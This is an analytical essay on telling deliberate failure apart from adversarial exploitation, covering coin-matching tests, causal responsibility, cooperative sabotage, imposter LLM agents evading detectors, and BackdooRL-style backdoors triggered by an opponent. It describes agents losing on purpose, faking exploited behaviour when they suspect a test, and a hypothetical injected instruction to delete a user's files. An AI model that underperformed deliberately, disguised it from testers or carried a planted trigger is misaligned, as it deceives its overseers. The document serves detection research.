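Testing the agent against an opponent that always shows heads separates the two explanations, because a deliberate loser can lose by matching heads. A random opponent does not separate them, because every policy loses about half its rounds to a fair coin.

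### Replacing the opponent

The replacement opponent might happen to exploit a weakness in the agent. An agent that always shows heads would lose every round to an opponent that does the same, without wanting to lose. A second series against an opponent that always shows tails guards against this. If the agent plays the same sequence in both series, each of its coins matches exactly one of the two opponents, so it loses 100 of the 200 rounds, whereas an agent that wants to lose loses all 200.

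A mistaken belief can also look like a wish to lose. Suppose an agent wants to win but expects its opponent to switch sides after every round. When the opponent shows heads, the agent expects tails next, so it shows heads in order to differ. This agent would lose nearly every round to either constant opponent, but it would have beaten the original alternating opponent. The two records together therefore rule out this mistaken belief as the explanation.

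Zhang, Huynh and Dyson (2023), in *Deliberately making miskates*, tried something close to this test on university students, who played the coin-matching game against computer opponents and won when the coins differed. The researchers told them to do either as well as they could or as badly as they could. In one experiment, 84 students played under both instructions.

| Computer opponent | Students' win rate when trying to win | Win rate when trying to lose |
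|---|---|---|
| Often repeated the same side | 66% | 39% |
| Often alternated | 60% | 42% |

The students' goal clearly affected their results, but they were not good at losing. The computer chose its coins in a random order for a third of the rounds, so even a student who lost as often as possible would have won about 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also had the students play an opponent that was random throughout, but left those rounds out of the analysis because no strategy could help against it.

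A loser as clumsy as these students would lose about 61 rounds out of 100 to the opponent that often repeated. An agent choosing at random would lose at least that many about 2 per cent of the time, so it could take several hundred rounds to tell the two apart with confidence. The table's clear predictions apply only to skilled losers, but an agent that has just lost 100 rounds out of 100 on purpose must be skilled.

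Gleave and colleagues found that the random and motionless robots almost never won the running game but won 30 to 50 per cent of games in the penalty shootout, so some kickers failed quite often even without an adversary. Replacing the adversary with such a robot helps to estimate how much of a failure would have happened anyway. An observer who skipped this step would attribute too much of the failure to the adversary.

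The new opponent may also find the same weakness as the old one. Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against retrained runners, and these adversaries also beat the original runner, which they had not trained against. If an observer had used one of them as the replacement, the runner would have kept losing, and the observer might have decided that the first adversary had not caused the losses. Simple opponents are less likely to lead to this mistake, although an early version of KataGo lost every game to a player that placed its stones at random.

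### Denying the opponent access to the agent

An opponent has to learn about an agent to exploit it, so removing the opponent's access to the agent should stop the losses. Bui and colleagues ran part of this test on the simulated robots. They blanked out all of the trained blockers' observations of the runner, while the runner could still see the blockers. The table gives results over 1,000 games for each pairing.

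| Blocker | Wins when it can see the runner | Wins when it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 38% | 1% |
| Adversary trained with Gleave and colleagues' method | 56% | 48% |
| Adversary trained with a later method | 68% | 65% |

The normal blocker was almost useless when it could not see the runner, but the adversaries hardly needed to see the runner because they had already learned in training how to make it fall.

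The sumo results were less clear. When the adversary trained with Gleave and colleagues' method could no longer see its humanlike opponent, its win rate fell from 22 per cent to zero, but the share of matches it won or drew rose from 61 to 83 per cent. It apparently needed to see its opponent to win but not to avoid losing.

Denying the adversary access to the agent is informative only if the denial starts before the match and covers records of the agent's play as well as the agent itself. Bui and colleagues showed how useful such records are to an adversary. They trained an "imitator", a network that learns from a victim's past behaviour to predict its next action, and gave the predictions to the adversary. In the humanlike sumo matches, this raised the adversary's win rate to 73 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the best earlier method.

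A thorough version of the test would train an adversary against a different victim, using the same method and amount of computing, and then have it play the agent in question. The cyclic adversary trained against KataGo came close to this when it played two other Go programs, and it won only a few per cent of those games. But agents trained in similar ways can share a weakness, so an adversary may have learned a lot about an agent it has never played.

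### Hiding the opponent from the agent

In the coin-matching game, hiding the opponent stops the deliberate loser from losing every round, because it needs to know what the opponent will show. The alternating agent still loses every round because it never used that information. The test requires that the deliberate loser had no earlier chance to learn the opponent's habit, or it could continue to match the coins from memory.

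The running game gives the opposite result, because the exploited runner depended on seeing its opponent and almost never lost to the adversary when masked. If masking ends a losing streak, that therefore suggests exploitation in the running game but deliberate losing in the other game. Before running the test, an observer has to work out which explanation depends on the agent seeing its opponent. This may be impossible in a complicated game where nobody knows how the suspected attack works.

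### Giving the agent private randomness

If a hidden coin toss determines what the agent shows, the agent will lose about half the rounds whether an adversary or its own goals caused the original failure. Its policy no longer affects its choices, so we can't infer its aims from the result.

Offering the agent the coin and letting it decide is more informative. An agent that wants to win and can learn from its losses should start using the coin and lose only about half the rounds, while an agent that loses deliberately should ignore it. The table shows no difference between the two explanations because the exploited agent there has a frozen policy and also ignores the coin.

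Animals seem able to randomize their own choices when they need to. *Strategic Information Processing from Behavioural Data in Iterated Games* (Harré, 2018) reanalysed about 268,000 rounds of the coin-matching game that three rhesus monkeys had played for rewards. One computer opponent looked for patterns in a monkey's last four choices, and another also looked for patterns in its recent rewards.

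Against the first opponent, the monkeys increasingly based each choice on whether they had just won, a pattern that opponent did not check for. By the end, whether one monkey had won the previous round gave almost one bit of information about its next choice, and one bit is the maximum for a choice between two sides. The second opponent could exploit this habit, and the monkeys relied on the previous round less and less when playing against it. They changed their policies according to what the opponent could exploit, which is good evidence that they were trying to win.

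*Impulsivity and Emotional Dysregulation Predict Choice Behavior During a Mixed-Strategy Game* used a similar program with people, and *Pupil Correlates of Decision Variables in Mice Playing a Competitive Mixed-Strategy Game* used one with mice. A player who chooses at random wins about half the rounds against such an opponent. A person who keeps losing many more than half must be predictable, but that could be because she has a habit she cannot break or because she wants to lose.

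A little randomness may not protect a victim from an adversary. The robots' policies in Gleave and colleagues' experiments were already partly random, and the adversaries still beat them. The Go and robot experiments did not test whether adding a new source of randomness would have stopped the victim's losses.

### Reversing the payoff

The observer now changes the rules so that the agent wins when the coins match. The result depends on who knows about the change. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction between pre-policy and post-policy changes to cases like this, in which each agent responds only to the changes it can see.

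If neither player knows, the coins keep matching and the agent wins every round under both explanations. If only the agent knows, the alternating agent still wins every round, and it would have no reason to change even if it could. The deliberate loser starts showing the opposite side from its opponent and loses all 100 rounds, so this case produces the largest difference in the table.

If the opponent also learns of the change, the difference disappears. An opponent that was exploiting the agent will now make its coins differ from the agent's, so the alternating agent goes back to losing every round. The deliberate loser also loses every round.

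The test can also miss an agent that loses deliberately for some further reason. If someone pays the agent for each pair of matching coins, it will keep matching them after the rules change and start to win. The observer would also have to remove the payment, as in the test for means and ends.

This test is hard to run on a program such as KataGo, because changing the rules of Go so that the loser wins would require retraining it. The retrained program might no longer have the weakness or the goal that the test was meant to find. The Go and robot experiments did not include this test.

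In the closest experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed what the students were trying to do and left the rules alone. They also found a possible sign of an agent's aim that requires no change to the game. Students followed the best strategy more consistently after a win than after a loss when they were trying to win, and the pattern reversed when they were trying to lose. But this comparison requires the agent to win some rounds, so it would not help with an agent that always loses.

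### When an agent does not adapt

An agent's failure to adapt is weaker evidence than successful adaptation, because it has more possible causes. The most common cause may be a frozen policy. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally check a model and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults. A test of such a system has to include the training process, for example by retraining the model under the changed conditions and comparing the two policies. Even then, the comparison only shows what the training tends to produce, so the original model might still have acquired a goal that nobody intended.

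A frozen policy can still respond to a change it can observe. The rule "show whatever the opponent is about to show" stays the same against every opponent, but the side of the coin it selects depends on the opponent's choice. A language model with frozen weights can likewise follow new rules in its instructions.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their method correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system under certain assumptions, including that every agent responds as well as possible to each change it knows about. The proof does not cover an exploited agent, which has already failed to respond well to its opponent and may want to win without knowing how to adapt.

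*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) helps explain why adapting is difficult. It proves that any agent able to do well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned at least an approximate model of what causes what in that environment. An agent without such a model will therefore fail to adapt to some changes, whatever its goals. The proof covers changes that hide some of the agent's inputs, but not changes to the payoff or tasks in which the agent's actions alter the environment.

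The results of these tests also depend on what the observer includes in the analysis. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. If the analysis includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, their method identifies the blueprint as the decision. If it omits the blueprint, the method identifies the thermometer. Similarly, in the coin-matching game, an observer who leaves out whoever wrote the child's card could mistake the card for the decision.

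Kenton and colleagues admit that their method can also overlook an agent that achieves its goal through another agent's policy. This could matter if an agent adopted a weak policy because it expected someone to train an adversary against it. Its moves during the match would not change in response to anything, so only the adversary would appear to have a goal.

### Agents that fail selectively or recognise a test

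An agent may want to lose only to certain opponents. A champion who always loses on purpose to one friend will play normally against anyone else, so a test that replaces the opponent will wrongly suggest that the friend was exploiting her. An observer could check this by keeping the friend as her opponent and changing how he plays. If he starts making obvious mistakes and she still loses, exploitation is unlikely. A hidden signal from the friend could also prompt her to lose, so the observer may need to control how the players communicate as well.

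Another agent might lose only when it thinks the result counts. If it suspects that an opponent showing heads every time is part of a test, it can alternate its own coins and lose 50 rounds, exactly as the exploited agent would. The observer can make the test harder to recognise by mixing it into ordinary play. Zhang and colleagues' opponents similarly showed predictable runs of ten coins between random ones, though not to hide a test.

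An agent that keeps finding new ways to lose as the opponent and the rules change is very probably trying to lose, because an exploited agent would have to be unlucky or mistaken in a different way each time. If the agent instead behaves as an exploited one would, that is weaker evidence of exploitation, because a careful agent that loses on purpose could fake this behavior. To do so, it would have to give up half its losses against the new opponent.

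### Tests on language models

Researchers have recently begun running such tests on language models, including tests that change the model's internal activity instead of its surroundings. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) argues that an agent's outputs alone are not enough to diagnose why it fails. It divides a decision into the agent's beliefs about its situation, its preferences among outcomes, and the mechanism that turns those beliefs and preferences into an action. An agent that loses deliberately does so because of its preferences, while an exploited agent loses because of false beliefs or a faulty mechanism.

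The researchers studied a language model moving around a simple grid described in text, where they knew the best action at every step. They distinguished information present in the model from information that controls what it does. The four-step argument about test scores also depends on this distinction.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) changed the environment instead. In one version of its grid, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent had to fetch a key. It succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs.

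In most runs, the agent left the key alone once it had no use for it, as expected under Kenton and colleagues' definition. The researchers conclude that objects that look like goals systematically influence the agent even when they serve no purpose. Some of the pickups may have been accidental, since the agent collected the key just by stepping onto its square. To apply the same method to failure, an investigator would remove whatever an agent could gain by failing and check whether it still failed.

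*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment on language models as they wrote programs in Python and C++. The researchers had identified 250 "goal heads", parts of the network that seem to carry the model's next sub-goal, meaning the step it is about to carry out. They altered the activity of these heads to substitute a different sub-goal, and another language model judged whether the program then followed it. The intervention counted as a success only if the model switched fully to the new sub-goal, without mixing in the old one.

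A successful intervention of this kind is stronger evidence than a correlation between a model's internal activity and its behaviour, because the researchers changed the activity and observed the effect on the behaviour. But the next step in a program is a much narrower goal than losing. None of these three experiments involved an adversary, so they do not show whether the methods could distinguish an exploited language model from one that was failing on purpose.

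## Dividing responsibility when agent and adversary both contribute

Often more than one change would end a failure. After the researchers patched KataGo, it stopped losing to the passing adversary, but replacing the adversary with an ordinary player would also have ended the losses. They required both a weakness in KataGo and an opponent that exploited it.

Under the usual legal test of causation, an event is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened but for that event. An exploited failure requires both the agent's weakness and the adversary, so both count as causes. The test does not measure how much each contributed, and it misses the actual cause when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome.

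### Actual causation

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) illustrates the problem with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so the bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw. Her throw therefore fails the but-for test, even though it broke the bottle.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation to handle such cases. They describe a situation by a set of variables, with an equation for how each depends on the others. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

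1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing the event would have prevented the outcome, perhaps while some other variables stay fixed.
3. No smaller part of the event meets condition 2.

Halpern and Pearl's 2001 and 2005 definitions of causation allow an observer to set the other variables, within limits, to values they never had. Halpern's 2015 definition allows the observer only to freeze them at their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so the observer can freeze that fact and remove Suzy's throw. The bottle then survives, which makes her throw a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle still breaks without it, whichever variables the observer freezes.

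The same reasoning applies to attackers. Suppose attackers A and B each plant an instruction to delete a user's files, on different web pages. The user's AI assistant reads A's page first and deletes the files, so nothing is left to delete when it reaches B's page. Only A's text caused the loss, even though B's would have caused it if A's had not been there.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this all-or-nothing notion into a number. They count the smallest number of other facts, k, that would have to change before the outcome depended on the event. The event's degree of responsibility is then

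1 / (k + 1)

or zero if the event is not a cause. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of her voters has a responsibility of 1, since any one of them could have changed the result. If she wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6.

For an exploited failure, let W be 1 if the agent has the weakness, A be 1 if the attacker uses it, and F be 1 if the agent fails. Then

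F = W × A

Changing either W or A prevents the failure, so k = 0 and both have a responsibility of 1.

Now suppose attackers A and B strike at the same moment, and either would have been enough:

F = W × max(A, B)

The failure depends on attack A only if B is removed, so k = 1 and A's responsibility is 1/2, as is B's. Fixing the weakness alone would still have prevented the failure, so the weakness's responsibility stays at 1. Under the 2015 definition, each attack is only part of a cause, which consists of both attacks together.

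| Situation | Weakness | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker | 1 | 1 | none |
| Two attackers at once, either sufficient | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A succeeds before B can | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With ten simultaneous attackers, each would have a responsibility of 1/10 and the weakness would still have 1. If one attacker exploited two weaknesses at once, and either was enough to cause the failure, the attacker would have 1 and each weakness 1/2. These numbers need not add up to 1, so a lower figure for each attacker does not raise the agent's.

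They also ignore skill and effort. An adversary that needed thousands of days of computing to beat a Go program has the same responsibility for a win as a player who found the weakness by placing stones at random.

The figures also depend on the observer's model. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a responsibility of 1 if the model allows a case in which Billy throws and misses, and 1/2 if it rules that case out because Billy never misses. The same choice would change A's figure in the last row of the table. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition that also considers what is normal, because people's judgements about causes depend on it. This dependence could lead people to blame an unusual attack more than a weakness that had always been there.

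### Failures that no agent could have avoided

If the opponent in the coin-matching game can see the agent's coin before choosing its own, every agent will lose every round. Yet if an observer holds the opponent's coin at heads and turns the agent's from heads to tails, the agent wins. By the definition of actual causation, the agent's choice of heads therefore caused its loss, with a responsibility of 1. Chockler and Halpern allow an observer to exclude cases that contradict how the situation works, such as one where the opponent fails to copy the agent's coin. With those cases excluded, the agent's responsibility falls to zero.

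Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, handle this more directly, by comparing what the agent did with what else it could have done. For an action a, an alternative a' and a bad outcome, they start from

d = max(0, P(outcome if a) - P(outcome if a'))

If both actions cost the agent the same, d is the degree of blameworthiness of a relative to a'. The overall degree of blameworthiness for a is the highest of these degrees across all alternatives. Against an opponent that sees the coin, d is zero for every alternative.

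Against an opponent that only knows the agent's habit, alternating loses every round, while a hidden coin toss would lose each round half the time, so d = 1/2. An agent that nobody could exploit would still have lost 50 of the 100 rounds on average. The other 50 losses are due to this agent's habit and equal its exploitability over the series.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make the same division in a variant of the trolley problem. If a bystander leaves a lever alone, six people die. If he pulls it, five still die, but the sixth dies with a probability of only 0.2. If he does nothing, his degree of blameworthiness is 0 for the five deaths and, ignoring costs, 0.8 for the sixth.

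When the alternative costs more than the action, they reduce blameworthiness by multiplying d by

(N - extra cost of a') / N

The observer chooses N, and a larger N gives less weight to what the agent would have had to give up to act differently. We do not usually blame someone for refusing to die to save another person, even if that was the only way to save them. Fixing a weakness can also involve a sacrifice, as when nine rounds of defensive training made KataGo worse at ordinary Go.

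The probabilities come from what the agent believed before it acted. If the alternating player thought there was a 1 per cent chance that its opponent had studied it, and otherwise expected the opponent to choose by coin toss, its blameworthiness for losing all 100 rounds would be about 0.01. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the observer substitute what the agent ought to have believed. They would not excuse a doctor for prescribing a dangerous drug just because he had not read the warnings. By this standard, a developer who released a Go program after researchers had published the cyclic attack would be more blameworthy for its losses than one who released it before.

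### Causing a failure and intending it

None of these numbers depends on whether the agent wanted to fail. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately. Roughly, an agent intends to affect an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. Such an agent intends to bring about the result it most prefers among those it thinks possible.

In one of their examples, a doctor operates on a patient with lung cancer, knowing that the operation is dangerous, and the patient dies. The doctor intended to operate, and the operation caused the death. He operated only because it could affect whether the patient lived, but he preferred a cure. Similarly, an exploited agent that chooses its moves to win causes its own loss through an action it intended, without intending the loss.

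A deliberate loser in the coin-matching game copies its opponent's coin in order to lose. If it knew it would lose the round whatever it showed, it would have no reason to copy. So it intends to affect the result, and it prefers to lose.

An agent can want a loss and cause it without intending it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a man who is on his way to murder his uncle and is so agitated that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and killed him, but he did not intend to run anyone over. Similarly, an agent might plan to throw a game near the end but fall into an adversary's trap long before then. Observers who found evidence of the plan could easily misread the loss as deliberate.

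An agent can also intend a failure that it could not have prevented. In a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith, unaware that Black would otherwise have persuaded him to shoot Smith. Jones intended and caused the death, but if Black was certain to succeed, Jones's blameworthiness for it is zero on this definition. An agent that deliberately loses a game to an opponent certain to beat it anyway also has zero blameworthiness for the loss.

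The definition specifies what it means to intend a failure, but not how an observer could detect that intent. It assumes the agent maximises expected utility and takes the agent's beliefs and preferences as given. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planners show why an observer cannot simply infer those preferences from behaviour.

### When a partner can wreck the task

In a game such as Go, an adversary that makes the victim do badly is also winning. In a cooperative task, the two agents share a reward, and a partner trained to minimise the victim's reward can do so by refusing to cooperate. Any victim would fail with such a partner, so we learn nothing about a particular victim from its failure.

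Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage, because the partner acts against its own reward in the game. They exclude it by requiring the adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one policy its partner could have:

minimize the victim's reward, subject to: the adversary's policy is a best response to some possible partner

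In a small example, the victim chooses A or B, and its partner chooses among several actions, including D and E. E gives the victim a reward of -1 whether it plays A or B, so an ordinary adversary always plays E. E is never the partner's best response, but D is its best response to B. If the victim always plays A, a rational adversary plays D, and the victim can learn from the result. By mixing A and B evenly, the victim can guarantee an average reward of 0.5 against any rational partner.

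To train such adversaries, Lauffer and colleagues add a third agent, the manipulator. The adversary trains only with the manipulator and tries to maximise its own reward. The manipulator adjusts its play so that the adversary learns habits that will work badly with the victim. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the new requirement changes nothing, because beating the victim is already a best response to the victim.

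The method was tested in a game where two agents earn a reward for collecting coins of the same colour, without seeing each other's position. One rational adversary looked for a low score for the victim. Another looked for high regret, meaning a partner with whom a comparison agent does well and the victim does badly.

| Victim's training | Reward in training | With an ordinary adversary | With a rational adversary seeking a low score | With a rational adversary seeking high regret |
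|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Regret-based, with rational partners | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial, with rational partners | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Adversarial, with ordinary adversaries | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary adversary collected no coins, so every victim scored zero with it. An observer who saw only that column could not tell a capable victim from the one in the last row, which never learned the game because its training partner sabotaged it.

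The regret-seeking adversary comes closest to isolating failures particular to one agent, because it looks for partners that another agent can work with. It found a serious weakness in the self-play victim. The other rational adversary barely lowered that victim's score, although a much lower score was possible, so a victim that passes one such search may still be fragile.

In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, a victim that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored 4.6 with a rational adversary. The victim expected both cooks to circle the kitchen clockwise, but the adversary went the other way, and each waited for the other to move aside. The adversary's habit would have worked well with a partner who shared it, so both agents' habits are but-for causes of the failure. Attributing the failure to a weakness in the victim assumes that a good cook should adapt to either direction.

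The experiments also produced agents that sabotaged on purpose. Two earlier methods try to create varied strategies by rewarding agents for doing well with their own partner and badly with others. In Overcooked, their agents scored 240 and 220 with their own partners but 1.25 and 2 with others, because they stood in front of the plates so that those partners could not serve any food. From the scores alone, this sabotage looks like a clash of strategies.

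Lauffer and colleagues confirmed the sabotage in the coin game by adding a square that took 0.1 points from both agents for each step either one spent there. An agent that merely coordinates badly has no reason to go there. Agents trained with one of the earlier methods learned to use the square when paired with others and lost many points. Agents trained under the rationality requirement avoided it.

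### Finding the faulty agent in a team

When a team of language-model agents fails at a task they divided up, developers want to know which agent to fix. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 records of failures from 127 such teams into a benchmark, Who&When. They define the decisive error as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success.

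This is a but-for test with a rule for breaking ties. The rule suits teams whose members all want to succeed, but an attacker's message usually comes before the mistake it causes, so applying the rule would tend to place responsibility on the attacker and overlook the agent's weakness. The definition also assumes that once a step is corrected, the later steps are correct too. Taken literally, that could make a harmless early slip count as decisive, because correcting it would also fix every later mistake.

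Three experts labelled the records by reading them. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels, and sometimes had to discuss cases before they agreed. Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step. The table averages GPT-4o's results with and without access to the task's correct answer.

| Method | Right agent, generated teams | Right agent, hand-built team | Right step, generated teams | Right step, hand-built team |
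|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Read the whole record at once | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Judge one step at a time | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |

Across both kinds of team, the best method for identifying the agent at fault was right 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 21 per cent for random choice. A different method was best at identifying the step, with 14.2 per cent accuracy against about 12 per cent by chance. On the longest records, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy at finding the step was close to zero. The methods did better at aggregate questions. For the hand-built team, all of them correctly identified the member that made decisive errors most often.

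Later work has gone beyond prompting a general-purpose model. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes AgenTracer, a smaller model that learns attribution from counterfactual replays of tasks. Replaying a task could in principle show whether a correction rescues it, whereas the experts had to judge this by reading.

Researchers still disagree about whether each failure has a single correct attribution. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) scores methods against one responsible agent and one decisive step, while *ASCon* (2026) uses more than 9,000 records in which several agents may be at fault. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that attribution is often ambiguous, so it has experts label failures from several perspectives. It also questions the reliability of benchmarks that rely on automatic labels. Such ambiguity is expected under the calculation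 of responsibility, which can assign a responsibility of 1 to each of two errors.

### Imposters and weak players in chess teams

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, studied teams in which one member might be working against the others. Four copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played chess against an engine of strong amateur level, discussing four candidate moves and voting on one. In some games, one agent on each turn was an imposter that argued for a weak move. In others, an honest but poor player replaced the imposter, which allowed a direct comparison between sabotage and incapacity.

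The table gives the median final position over 20 games, in hundredths of a pawn.

| Team | No warning | Warned that an imposter may be present |
|---|---|---|
| Four honest, capable agents | +198 | +46.5 |
| One weak but honest agent | +91 | +64 |
| One early imposter | -116 | +72 |
| One highly evolved imposter | -284.5 | +145 |

The team lost 314 points with the early imposter, about three times the 107 it lost with the weak player. Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that a team can absorb an incompetent member but not a deceptive one. The drop of 107 was not statistically significant, but it exceeds the 100 points they treat as a meaningful difference, so 20 games may have been too few to detect real harm.

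The agents were poor at telling the two apart. When the researchers asked the same model to judge complete discussions, it missed 61 per cent of the imposters, mostly because it assumed that anyone who argued sincerely for a plausible move was honest. Warned agents tended to accuse the weakest honest player. Some took their own mistakes as proof of sabotage, and one concluded that "I must have been the imposter".

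The warning helped when there was an imposter but otherwise did harm. Le Mercier and colleagues got better results from a small separate model that read the discussion and silently expelled suspects. It removed the highly evolved imposter in 89 per cent of games and expelled only one honest agent, and the team finished at +262. Expulsion was easier in those games because the imposter was always the same agent, whereas in the others the role moved around at random.

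Imposters can also adapt to a detector. A simple classifier based on word pairs scored 0.99 out of 1 at identifying early imposters, on a measure that combines missed imposters and false accusations. After the imposters evolved to evade detection, the classifier scored 0.02.

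## Agents built to lose when an opponent gives a signal

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour built into a model that appears only on a particular signal, called the trigger. If the hidden behaviour is losing and the trigger is something an opponent does, the agent will look like the victim of an adversarial policy. In both cases, an agent that plays well against everyone else loses when one opponent does something strange, but the backdoored agent loses because its developer trained it to.

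### How BackdooRL trains an agent to lose

Most earlier backdoors in game-playing agents required an attacker who could edit what the agent observed, for example by adding a small patch to the picture in an Atari game. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) showed in *BACKDOORL* that an opponent could trigger a backdoor through its own movements. They imagine a user who gets an agent from a malicious developer and can read the agent's program but can't tell what the weights of its neural network will make it do.

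The researchers began by training a policy to lose quickly. They froze an opponent and used reinforcement learning to maximise

sum over steps t of γ^t × (c - R(t))

R(t) is the reward the agent would normally receive at step t, γ gives later steps less weight, and c is a negative number. Reversing the reward makes the agent try to lose, and c penalises it for every step it takes before losing. The resulting policy lost in 12 to 51 per cent fewer steps than an agent that did nothing, so, like a deliberate loser, it was using some skill to lose.

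They then combined this policy with a normal one, so that the agent plays to lose if the opponent has given the trigger and otherwise plays to win. A user could easily find such a rule in a program. To hide it, the researchers recorded games in which an agent followed the rule, and trained a single network to imitate both kinds of play. The network has a memory, so it can keep losing after the trigger has ended. Because the memory fades, the agent has to lose fast.

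The trigger was the opponent briefly standing still. The researchers chose it because it is less conspicuous than an odd movement but still differs from normal play.

They tested the method on simulated robots like those Gleave and colleagues used. In Run to Goal, two robots face each other and race to finish lines on opposite sides. The other games were sumo and the contest between a runner and a blocker. The last three columns show the backdoored agent's results after the trigger.

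| Game | Ordinary agent wins | Backdoored agent wins without trigger | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, four-legged | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% | 2.4% | 73.8% |
| Run to Goal, humanlike | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% | 69.3% | 20.8% |
| Runner and blocker | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% | 0% | 83.0% |
| Sumo, humanlike | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% | 54.7% | 34.4% |

The trigger reduced the agent's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points, but it did not always make the agent lose more often. In the humanlike version of Run to Goal, losses fell from 52.2 to 20.8 per cent because most games ended in a draw.

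The agents lost more often when the trigger lasted longer. In the runner and blocker game, the agent won 27.8 per cent of games when its opponent stood still for 5 steps, but lost all 1,000 games when its opponent stood still for 30. In Run to Goal with four-legged robots, extending the trigger from 5 steps to 100 cut the agent's win rate from 40.9 to 5.0 per cent. An opponent that stands still for 100 steps should be giving its rival a head start, so better play by the opponent can't explain these losses. A long pause has a drawback for the attacker, because people are more likely to notice it.

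### Comparing a planted trigger with an adversarial policy

An observer who watched only the matches could easily confuse the two cases. In both, the agent has ordinary results until it meets one opponent that behaves oddly. The cases may differ if that opponent then stops playing properly. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that a triggered agent goes on failing even if its opponent then stands still or moves at random. KataGo, by contrast, loses its ring of stones only if the adversary goes on to capture it. This test might not work in the running game, where the runner fell without the adversary touching it.

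The clearest difference is which agent was trained to bring about the loss. KataGo's training rewarded it for winning, and the adversary learned through its own training how to make KataGo lose. In BackdooRL, the losing agent's own training rewarded losing, and the opponent needs only to know the trigger. But an opponent's lack of skill does not prove that there is a backdoor, since the child with the card had no skill either. Records of the agent's training would be much better evidence.

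An agent can be built to fail on a signal without having any skill at losing. Guo and colleagues also tested agents that responded to the trigger by standing still or moving at random. These agents failed less often than the ones trained to lose fast, at most 39.4 per cent of the time for four-legged robots and 75.9 per cent for humanlike ones. Their developer wanted them to lose, but the trigger only made them stop playing competently. Proof of a backdoor therefore shows that someone intended the failure, but not that the agent has the goal of losing.

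Training an agent to lose when it sees a chosen signal can teach it to respond to much more than that signal. Guo and colleagues found that actions quite different from the real trigger could set off the same collapse. Their sumo agents were likely to fail against almost any behaviour unlike that of a normal opponent. KataGo's natural weakness is also broad, covering rings of many shapes, so the breadth of a weakness is weak evidence of its origin.

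Retraining on normal games can weaken a backdoor but doesn't remove it. Wang, Javed and colleagues trained their agents on 1,000 more normal games. The win rate after the trigger rose from 23.8 to 39.0 per cent in the four-legged Run to Goal, and by 7 and 12 percentage points in two other games, but fell from 9.9 to 5.0 per cent in the humanlike Run to Goal. Training for longer made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that because normal games rarely contain the trigger, the agent doesn't forget how to lose. Similarly, self-play may leave natural weaknesses in place because copies of an agent seldom exploit them.

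Training on examples of the failure helps against both planted triggers and natural weaknesses. Guo and colleagues took games that a triggered agent had lost, replaced its moves with better ones and trained it on the corrected games. This raised its win rate by at least 3 points more than retraining on normal games did. KataGo also learned to handle the cyclic attacks it had trained on, but newly trained adversaries then found others. Removing a planted trigger would not prevent such attacks either, because a backdoored agent can also have natural weaknesses.

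It may be most useful to compare the agent with agents that other people trained. A developer can choose almost any trigger, and Guo and colleagues gave each of their backdoored agents a different one, so there is no reason to expect independently trained agents to share a trigger. But the cyclic attack works against Go programs from several teams once a person adapts it, so an observer would have to test adapted versions of an attack as well as its exact moves. The agents would also have to be independently trained, since copies of one backdoored model all respond to the same trigger.

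### Searching for the trigger

Guo and colleagues look for a backdoor by training an opponent to make the suspect agent perform badly. The opponent acts for 10 or 40 steps, depending on the game, and then stands still for 50 while the researchers measure the agent's performance. If the agent falls over or earns an unusually low reward, they count the opponent's actions as a trigger. They repeat the search from many starting conditions because a trigger may work only from some of them.

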